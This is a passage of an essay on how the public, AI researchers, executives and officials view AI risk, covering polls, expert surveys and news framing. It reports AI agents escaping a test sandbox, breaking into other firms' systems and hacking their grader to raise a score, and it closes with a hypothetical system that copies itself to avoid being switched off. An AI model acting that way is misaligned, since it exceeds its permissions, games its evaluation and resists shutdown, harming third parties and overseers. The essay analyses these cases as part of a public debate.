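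Party loyalty explains some of the answers too. In 2023, under a Democratic president, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2026, under a Republican president, the share had fallen to 49 per cent among Republicans and risen to 56 per cent among Democrats. The fall came mostly from conservative Republicans and the rise mostly from liberal Democrats. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a wider split on whether the risks of AI are very serious, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans saying they are.

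Some Republicans were presumably judging the government or the companies close to it, since AI did not become safer for them during those three years. Officials have a fair reason to discount that part of the worry. But the two parties' shifts almost cancelled out, and the national figure has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent every year since 2023. About half of Republicans still say AI is developing too fast, according to the AP-NORC poll.

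### The public and the insiders on the same questions

The largest direct comparison comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which in 2024 surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people in the United States who had published work on AI. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The gap was wider on whether AI would improve how people do their jobs. The Next Web (2026) repeated the job figures, which date from 2024, alongside findings from 2026.

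A newer and much smaller study covers more of the differences between the two groups. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry with 212 members of the public. They recruited respondents in 2025 through Reddit and other social media, university email lists, industry contacts and SurveySwap, a site where people fill in each other's questionnaires. They excluded self-described practitioners who rated their knowledge of AI below three out of five. Respondents rated most statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

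| Question | Public | Insiders | Gap in points | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% | 50 | Pew Research Center |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 17% | 56% | 39 | Pew Research Center |
| That effect will be negative | 35% | 15% | 20 | Pew Research Center |
| AI cannot be creative (strongest answer only) | 74% | 32% | 42 | Loakman and Lin |
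| AI's present effect on society is negative | 83% | 46% | 37 | Loakman and Lin |
| AI brings no net benefit to any area listed | 56% | 21% | 35 | Loakman and Lin |
| AI's future effect on society will be negative | 77% | 51% | 26 | Loakman and Lin |
| Companies should not train AI on public data without consent | 90% | 64% | 26 | Loakman and Lin |

The insiders are more optimistic in every row. But about half of Loakman and Lin's practitioners expect the technology they work on to be bad for society, so worry about AI is not limited to the public. Most practitioners, like the public, oppose training AI on other people's work without permission. The two groups roughly agree about which areas AI helps and harms, and both rank the reliability of information as the area it harms most. They differ least on whether AI can think or be conscious, an idea that about half of each group strongly rejects.

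Pew's experts appear far more positive about AI than these practitioners, probably in good part because of who answered each survey. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for using a panel of regular survey-takers, all of them American. Their own sample has a worse problem, because it consists of volunteers, mostly Europeans aged about 30 to 45. Among the members of the public in their sample, 77 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect in the future, compared with 40 per cent in Pew's random sample of Americans in 2026. Pew's question allowed people to say that the good and bad would balance, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People with a grievance against AI may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

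The sample included only 76 practitioners. Of these, 46 per cent were negative about the present and 51 per cent about the future, so the apparent drop in their optimism amounts to about four people.

Insiders may see AI more favourably because they understand it better. People who already like a technology are also more likely to build a career on it. Loakman and Lin add that insiders are often very well paid, and that faster research helps their careers while other people's jobs come under threat. About 30 per cent of the public sample worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. General technical experience therefore does not seem to lead people to share the insiders' view, which counts against a simple version of the idea that knowledge explains the gap.

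### What researchers expect to go wrong

AI researchers can be optimistic overall and still think a catastrophe is possible. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The mean estimate was 16.2 per cent.

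The median, or middle answer, was 5 per cent, while the mean, or average, was 16.2 per cent. The mean was higher because some researchers gave very high numbers. For example, five answers of 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 per cent would produce the same median and mean. Sceptics may prefer to quote the median and campaigners the mean, but the answers were too spread out for either figure to represent a consensus.

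Wording affected the experts' answers too. Other researchers in the same survey answered a question about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was higher, at 10 per cent. If the two groups had similar views, this figure should have been no higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. So AI researchers are as open to suggestion as people who answer telephone polls, and their percentages should not be treated as measurements.

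About two-thirds of the researchers nevertheless thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median researcher in 2023 could have expressed concern about human survival in Quinnipiac's poll and disagreed with Yudkowsky in YouGov's. The public and the researchers may be closer on extinction than the table suggests.

More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts about less extreme disasters over a shorter period for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. In late 2025, they took 272 experts from many countries through three rounds covering 24 kinds of risk. For each risk, the experts spread their estimates over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to late 2030.

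The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The most severe was AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the design of weapons, at 21.5 per cent. That figure covers both misuse by people and loss of control, in which systems act against human wishes. The race between developers came next at 16.6 per cent. The experts gave lower estimates assuming practical safety measures, but five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including inequality and unemployment.

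The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower here than in Grace's survey. It included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy. A large enough cyberattack could meet the financial threshold without killing anybody. Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have had different harms in mind.

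The numbers are also suspiciously high when taken together. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 15 per cent. The risks overlap, so the estimates imply less than an 85 per cent chance of catastrophe, but few of the experts would probably have given a figure near that if asked directly. People who agree to three rounds of questions about AI risk may also take it more seriously than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what the experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

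The ranking is more useful than the percentages. The experts took weapons, concentrated power and job losses all seriously, so they did not treat one worry as a distraction from the others. They also judged that AI users and the general public were most exposed to the risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for reducing them.

Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. The tournament's AI specialists gave about that figure, but its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave less than half of 1 per cent. The superforecasters' estimate gives better support for calling the fear exaggerated than the Pew experts' optimism does, because Pew asked about AI's overall effect on the country.

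### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, but worry about jobs is common in other countries too. In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed in 2026, more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to create them.

The fear is stronger in rich countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones. In the typical high-income country 55 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, against 36 per cent in the typical middle-income one. Part of the difference is uncertainty, since a third of people in middle-income countries weren't sure, and more than a quarter had heard nothing about AI. Beliefs about inequality follow the same pattern. In the United States 46 per cent expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, against 13 per cent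 in Colombia.

People who expect AI to cause harm are not always mainly worried about it. South Koreans are among the most likely to predict lost jobs and greater inequality, yet 61 per cent of them are equally concerned and excited. Another 21 per cent are mainly excited, more than twice the share of Americans who are. Israel is the only country surveyed where the mainly excited outnumber the mainly concerned.

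Gallup's results seem to contradict this. In 34 of the 37 countries it polled, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Diego-Rosell (2026), writing for Gallup in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that worry is high in Western countries. Much of the difference probably comes from the answers each poll offered. Across the countries Pew surveyed, the most common answer, at a median of 41 per cent, was that people were equally excited and concerned. Many of those people could honestly tell Gallup that they felt positive about AI.

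So responses to AI differ between countries, and the American mood is not universal. Americans may have learned something about AI that others have yet to learn, or they may be reacting to their own companies and politics. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, but concern also rose elsewhere between 2025 and 2026, by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands.

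### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In February 2026, 67 per cent of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. The parties again changed places, as the share rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans.

In between, Pew found much less distrust when it asked about the country instead of its government. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found in 2025 that 44 per cent of Americans trusted the US to regulate AI effectively and 47 per cent had little or no trust in it. Distrust probably did not fall by 15 points in one year and then rise by 20 in the next. People may have thought of the president when asked about the government, and of the nation's institutions or experts when asked about the country.

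Elsewhere, trust varies widely. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries. About eight in ten people in Pakistan and Bangladesh trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with about four in ten or fewer in Chile, Colombia and Peru. Across the 12 countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China to regulate AI, 35 per cent the United States and 34 per cent the European Union.

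A year earlier, in 25 other countries, the EU had come first and China last. Because Pew surveyed different countries each time, the change in ranking doesn't show that trust in China has risen worldwide. People who liked China were much more willing to trust it on AI, so many of them were probably judging the country rather than its AI laws.

### Researchers are not decision-makers

Pew's experts had published work on AI, and Loakman and Lin's practitioners study or build it. Few of them can decide whether a company releases a model or Congress passes a law. These surveys therefore measure the gap between the public and people who know the technology well. The gap may be wider or narrower between the public and the chief executives, investors and politicians who control the technology's pace.

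We have to judge what those people think mainly from their public statements, and they have reasons to be careful in public. Loakman and Lin kept their survey anonymous and collected few personal details because some respondents might disagree with their employers. A chief executive who calls for a slowdown or promises that AI will be safe speaks under his own name to customers, investors and regulators, and the public is inclined to discount what he says. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 per cent trusted them a lot.

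## Why company leaders and officials discount the worry

In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained on a podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by spreading a "doomer narrative" that predicted an AI catastrophe. He called it science fiction and "extremely hurtful", according to Deccan Herald. A month later Sam Altman of OpenAI, puzzled that people and companies weren't using AI more, told a conference that its spread felt "sort of surprisingly slow" and that he had expected less resistance.

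In May the Axios reporter Madison Mills, quoted by Futurism, wrote that executives at several leading AI companies were also surprised by the bad polls, because they saw AI as being as inevitable as the internet. Rahul Vohra, who runs the email company Superhuman Mail, said his company didn't "really see" the negative polling.

President Donald Trump went further in September. On the 12th Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", and told a reporter who asked whether he was minimising the risks, "I'm not downplaying." A day later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against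 AI and data centres, the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports. He also telephoned a conference in Los Angeles while Huang was on stage. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the fears "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world.

Company leaders and officials who discount the worry may have looked at the evidence and reached a different conclusion from the public. They may stand to lose money, or fear that a rival will overtake them. They may think nobody can stop AI, or that someone has misled the public. Several of these explanations can be true of one person, and none of them settles whether that person is right. But each would lead us to expect different behavior, so we can check them against what leaders have said and done.

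### Honest disagreement

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most careful case for discounting a loss of control. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, wrote it with Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but stayed under human control.

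The first argument is that AI will spread slowly. A new method has to be invented and then built into a useful product, and getting people to change how they work takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to rearrange their factories around production lines. People adopt AI even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was no help in predicting the disease.

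This caution is also their main reason for doubting a catastrophe. Nobody will put an AI system in charge of something important until it has done well at less important things. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will switch it off and redesign it. A system that takes orders too literally would therefore fail long before it had any power.

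The harder case is a system that behaves well only until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they consider it an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a system, use other AI to catch it lying, and strengthen the banks, power grids and computer networks it might attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative risk", meaning that research might show the danger to be zero. They think it is like the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The real chance was either zero or 100 per cent, and more measurements showed which. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement now can tell us what governments will do.

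That is a good reason to do the research, which they support, but a poor one to stop worrying before the results are in. The astronomers kept watching YR4. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly objects that the two label a risk "speculative" and then give speculative risks low priority. It also disputes their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is a nearly meaningless idea.

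An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence for each side. OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment. The agents got online and broke into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training.

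The damage was small, people noticed, and OpenAI stopped to deal with it, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But they also expect the risks to come mainly from using AI and much less from developing it, and OpenAI was still testing these agents. Customers' caution does not protect against harm that a system causes before anyone has bought it.

### How precautions could do harm

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic precautions to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they call "nonproliferation", could make the world more dangerous. Governments might require licences to build it, restrict chip exports, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

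If superintelligence is coming, they admit, such a policy is appealing and may even be necessary. But if AI is a normal technology, they argue, the policy would concentrate power in a handful of companies. Thousands of products would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access needed to study safety. Hospitals and software makers would have weaker tools for finding security flaws in their own systems, while determined attackers trained their own AI.

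They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to take a blow and recover. An AI model can't distinguish a persuasive email written for an advertiser from one written for a fraudster, so a rule inside the model won't stop fraud. Better email filters will stop some of it, whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders would likewise help against terrorists, whether or not they use AI.

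In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two answer the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary action by government. They point to encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The American government restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a back door into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. They add that openly available AI models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain very little time.

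The same essay contains two admissions that weaken its case. The first is that when the internet was new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and earlier government action might have spared people some of that harm. The second is that the United States has so far done little to build the resilience it recommends. If a government rejects restrictions because resilience is better, but then doesn't fund resilience, people have neither protection.

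They also grant that some of their own proposals, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if one were ever built. The likelihood of that matters a great deal, but they refuse to put a number on it. They say everybody's figures are guesswork because there is no useful set of past cases and no exact theory from which to calculate one. This is a fair criticism of any calculation that starts from a list of feared inventions, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure the chance is negligible.

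They are sceptical about loss of control but take the other worries seriously. They write that if AI is normal, job losses in particular trades, inequality and mass surveillance matter more than runaway machines. They suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. An official who discounted loss of control for their reasons would presumably be working on these problems and on strengthening hospitals and power grids. Trump gave no specifics when he spoke of guardrails in Ireland.

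### Yampolskiy's list of sceptics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks the danger from AI is obvious and asks in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) why intelligent people deny it. He describes several kinds of sceptic. Some are not experts, and others are experts in building AI who know little about making it safe. Some are professional sceptics who belong to sceptics' societies. Others haven't read the literature, or have met only weak arguments for the danger. The rest have money or a career at stake. He also sorts their objections into six classes.

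| Class | One of the objections | Yampolskiy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far away | Making it safe may take even longer |
| Technical | We can always turn it off | We can't simply turn off a computer virus |
| AI safety | Nobody can study the problem before the machine exists | Researchers already publish work on it |
| Ethical | A superintelligence would be kind | Intelligence doesn't imply kindness |
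| Bias | Most AI researchers aren't worried | This misstates their views, and a vote can't settle a fact |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent the problems | Laws haven't stopped hacking or spam |

The list helps readers see what kind of claim someone is making. When Huang says that frightening talk scares off investors, he is raising the objection that Yampolskiy calls "Keep it quiet" and classifies under bias. It concerns the effects of a warning, not whether the warning is true.

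But the classification assumes that the sceptics are wrong. None of its types describes someone who has read the best arguments and found them weak, though that is a fair description of Narayanan and Kapoor. Yampolskiy writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the literature and stay unconvinced. He borrows the word "denial" from the dispute over climate change and calls his section on remedies "countermeasures". In places he is more careful. He calls the sceptics smart and ethical, and he says "skepticism" is a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, since the evidence for that danger is weaker than the evidence for harms from existing systems.

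He also relies on a consensus among AI safety researchers, but calls the opinion of most AI researchers irrelevant. People who feared AI were more likely to go into AI safety, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as is the optimism of people who chose to build AI. Much like the people who use the Luddite label, he describes his opponents' faults before showing that their views are mistaken.

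### Money

Yampolskiy quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. If money explains the dismissal, the people with the most to lose from a slowdown should be the most dismissive. Huang fits this well. His company, Nvidia, makes the chips that AI data centres run on, and in February 2026 it was the world's most valuable company, at $4.5 trillion. The Associated Press reports that on the Monday after Amodei called for a slower pace, share prices slipped because investors thought demand for chips might fall.

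Amodei and Altman have fortunes at stake too, yet both now say the industry should slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor work at a university and still think the fear of losing control is exaggerated. So money can't fully explain the disagreement, though it may well affect how forcefully people argue and how closely they examine the other side's evidence.

David Sacks, an investor who used to be Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that the companies calling for a slowdown were not being purely altruistic, because they would face huge claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. That may be so, but a company has this financial motive only if its products could enable such an attack, which is what these companies have been warning about.

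The wish to win votes, an elected official's equivalent of the profit motive, doesn't explain Trump's position. Many voters oppose new data centres and worry about jobs and their children's education, and AI has become a liability for him before the midterm elections in November. Trump went on supporting data centres even as candidates of both parties were backing away from them.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

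Some critics say the warnings themselves serve commercial interests. They argue that a company makes its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous, or that big companies want rules small ones can't afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets rules written to suit itself. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team Google Brain, said in 2023 that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available models.

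Huang hinted at the same thing in January. According to PC Gamer, he asked why AI pessimists were talking to governments about regulations that would "suffocate startups". When his interviewer, Elad Gil, asked whether the aim was regulatory capture, Huang said he didn't know, and he admitted that the pessimists say "a lot of very sensible things". But he also called the intentions of chief executives who warn about AI "deeply conflicted", according to Briefly's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI doomerism*. Sacks explicitly used the words "regulatory capture" after Amodei's essay in September.

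This has some merit. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* points out. Amodei writes that the leading developers would keep their commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are now well ahead of everyone else, and companies in the lead usually welcome a slowdown more than their rivals do. Anthropic also did not sign a July industry letter in favour of open models, according to Willison (2026), although it says it has never asked for a ban on them.

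Trump, by contrast, asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the rules would protect Anthropic from competition, while Trump thought strong rules would ruin it. These claims are hard to reconcile, but each man used his as a reason to distrust Amodei.

The warnings have worked badly as advertising. Paul Krugman counts the companies' predictions of mass unemployment among the reasons Americans dislike AI. Investors sold shares when Amodei asked for a slower pace, though they may find a dangerous product more exciting than customers do. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the argument that people could lose control of AI can't have begun as their marketing, even if they have since found it useful.

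The sales-talk charge also fits badly with the Luddite label, because someone who wants less of a technology has no reason to exaggerate what it can do to sell more of it. Elon Musk was on the list for the Luddite Award in the same month that he helped fund OpenAI. Amodei writes that critics have accused him of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

The two charges are consistent if the company heads are cynical and the people who believe them are Luddites. Supporting that claim would require evidence that the company heads don't believe their own warnings. It is easier to show that they would profit from the warnings, but they would also profit from a true warning if it brought them customers.

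### Rivalry between companies and with China

Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. A company gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race and 1 if it slows down alone. Whatever its rival does, a company gains a point by racing. So both race and get 2 points each, although they would each have got 3 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the idea to the AI companies in July 2026.

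If rivalry keeps leaders from acting, we would expect them to admit the danger, refuse to slow down alone and welcome a rule that binds everyone. Altman came close to this in September, when he wrote that slowing down would be worth it and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He also said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

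Sacks replied to such requests by telling the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. He is right that they can slow work on their own models without permission, and OpenAI had paused its training in July. But a company that slows down alone does nothing about the models its rivals are training, and Amodei points out that some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

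The scores in the example also assume that winning is good. If racing could kill everyone, a company that wins but loses control of its system gains nothing, and racing while the others slow down might be worth less than the 3 points for slowing down together. Each company would then be glad to slow down if it could be sure the others were doing so too. A leader who believes in the danger therefore has good reason to want inspections. If a leader says he would slow down if his rivals did, we can ask whether he supports outside inspections.

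Trump said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", and according to the Associated Press, he also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. This makes sense for weapons or markets, where the winner controls what it has won. It makes much less sense for the risk of losing control of AI, because it hardly matters which country built an AI that nobody can correct.

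Rivalry also can't explain why Trump says there is no danger, because a person can want to win the race and still see a danger in AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said he wanted to keep America's edge and also wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away". Trump may find it more comfortable to believe the race is safe because he has already decided to join it, but that is a guess that his remarks can't confirm.

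Amodei, too, wants America to stay ahead. According to The Indian Express, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and says a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States and its allies. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto quotes, called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and keep China out of global governance. China would agree to a slowdown that kept it in second place only if it were very worried about losing control of AI.

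Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition will make countries careless with AI. They compare AI with nuclear power. A badly run reactor mostly harms the country that built it, and countries did not race to build reactors as they raced to build nuclear weapons. However, this argument is about accidents with ordinary uses of AI and leaves out military AI. An AI that escaped human control could spread beyond the country that made it.

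### The belief that nobody can stop it

The executives who compared AI to the internet were surprised by the polls, which would make sense if they believed AI's adoption was inevitable. People who are sure that everyone will eventually use a product tend to see objections as a delay. Altman's remarks fit this explanation, since he talked about how slowly the economy was absorbing AI as though acceptance were only a matter of time.

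Past inventions support this belief less than its holders suppose. The government's failure to hold back encryption supports it. But public opposition held back nuclear power in many countries, as Narayanan and Kapoor note. William Quinn, a historian of financial bubbles, said in a Deccan Herald article that he couldn't remember another boom with "such active hostility". People had feared electricity, bicycles and cars, he said, but they had also been hopeful. If he's right, earlier booms are a poor guide to whether the public will accept this one.

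Some leaders are less sure that AI's spread is inevitable. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, warned in January that AI would lose its "social permission" to use so much energy unless it did something useful for people and communities.

Even if advanced AI is inevitable, that doesn't answer most of the worries about it. Cars may have been inevitable, but governments had a choice about seat belts and speed limits, and could have introduced them sooner. Similarly, someone could be certain that superintelligence will arrive one day and still think it matters a great deal whether it arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

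### The belief that someone has misled the public

Huang and Trump both say the public has been hearing the wrong things. Huang blames a narrative, and Trump blames a conspiracy whose members he doesn't name. If they were right, people who know more about AI should worry less, and the people closest to it should worry least. Polls partly support this. In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are less concerned than others. But Americans' worry rose as they learned more, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have now asked for help preparing to slow AI down.

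Huang's best example is about jobs. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reports, he said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help, but that their predictions will backfire. If they persuade graduates not to become software engineers, and the country turns out to need more engineers than ever, the graduates and the country both lose. A false alarm can do real harm this way, and the people who make confident predictions about jobs rarely suffer it themselves. The example has little bearing on loss of control, since people who warn about that aren't telling students to choose a different career.

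He also complained that "90% of the messaging" is about doom, and that this frightens people away from investing in AI that would be safer and more useful. He gave no source for the figure. Investors showed little sign of being frightened in January, when his company was the most valuable in the world.

If the public has been misled about AI, its makers are partly responsible. When the television host Jimmy Fallon asked Bill Gates whether we would still need humans, Gates replied, "Not for most things." Company heads have spoken for years about the chance of human extinction. Futurism observes that this makes it impossible to separate AI's bad reputation from what the industry itself has said. People also draw on their own experiences, such as scams, polluted air near a data centre in Memphis, and employers who blame AI for layoffs. A leader who attributes all of the worry to a "narrative"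 sees no need to look into these causes.

### Leaders who share the fear and go on building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. The first, he writes, is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems increasingly help to build the next ones. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

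He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic commits itself to this whatever the others do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone keeps to it.

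Altman said he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. Alberto reports that Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were supportive too.

Workers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies had spoken first, publishing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. By early August 1,324 people had signed it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Zvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement, and that it noticeably raised his hopes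 of humanity's survival.

The employees asked only for the means to slow AI development, and signing didn't commit anyone to slowing down. A company can endorse that without changing its plans for the next model. But it is hard to claim that only ignorant people are afraid of AI when chief scientists signed the request.

Trump dismissed the worry when he talked about robots, but Amodei doesn't, since he describes the danger in more detail than most of his critics do. It's still unclear how much the fear changes what he does.

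Amodei's defence of building AI is that if Anthropic stopped, humanity would either lose the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His argument is serious, but it depends on a careful company making the race safer, and such a company might instead just add another competitor. OpenAI's founders started it partly out of worry about AI, and former employees who wanted more caution then started Anthropic, but the two companies now lead the race that Amodei wants to slow down.

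He also says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers anything about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory work, but a pause would also have given governments time to write laws and negotiate, which they could have started while models were weak. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's essay of June 2026, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If politics is that slow, three more years would have been useful to governments.

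Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expects progress to keep seeming fast. His position is fairly close to that of the Americans who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down, and some way from that of those who wanted a stop. People who want a stop could fairly complain that he has heard their worry and decided to take the risk on their behalf.

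A leader who agrees with the fear and keeps building can reduce that suspicion by saying in advance what result would make him stop, and who other than him would decide whether it had happened. Amodei's evaluators are a step toward this because they could tell the public if Anthropic broke its promises. He says they would verify, report and help to assess, but he doesn't say they could stop a training run. His other two steps need governments to take part, and the president whose help he and Altman were asking for called the whole thing a hoax within two days.

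## How news coverage affects whether the risk is taken seriously

When Trump dismissed the fear of AI in September 2026, he said robots were not going to take over the world, though Amodei, whose essay had started the dispute, had written about hijacked computers. Most people know the argument that people could lose control of AI only from headlines, films and other people's summaries. If they see only a silly version of it, they have little reason to look for a better one.

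### From the newsroom to the reader

A reporter has to leave most of what she knows out of a story. Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue so as to suggest what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. A story can do this without a single false sentence. Researchers think it works roughly like this:

1. An editor decides that an event is news. Communication researchers call this agenda-setting, because it affects which subjects people think about at all.
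2. A reporter decides whom to quote. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, use the word "standing" for having a voice in the news. People with standing argue their own case, and powerful people get it more easily.
3. The editor picks a headline and a picture, and the reporter picks a comparison, such as a film or an earlier accident.
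4. These choices remind the reader of some things she already believes and not of others.
5. She gives those beliefs more weight when she makes up her mind.

Suppose a reader scores the usefulness of AI at +4 and its danger at −6. With equal weights, her overall view is −1. A sober report of a failed safety test might lead her to give danger 70 per cent of the weight, which lowers her view to −3. A story illustrated with a film robot might make the danger seem fanciful, so that she gives it only 30 per cent, which raises her view to +1. Her scores for usefulness and danger stay the same in both cases. A story that gave her new evidence could change the scores themselves, which would be informing her rather than just framing the issue.

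Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) note in *Disappointment or hype?* that people rarely just adopt the frame of a news story, and that their education, values and experience of the subject all affect how they interpret it. The press and people in power also influence each other. Officials read the leading newspapers, and reporters depend on officials and companies for much of their material.

### One warning written four ways

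Suppose engineers at an AI company give a system a task and let it find information showing that they plan to switch it off. In some runs, it copies itself to another machine before it is switched off. One of the engineers says publicly that the company should not release the system yet. Newspapers could report this in at least four ways.

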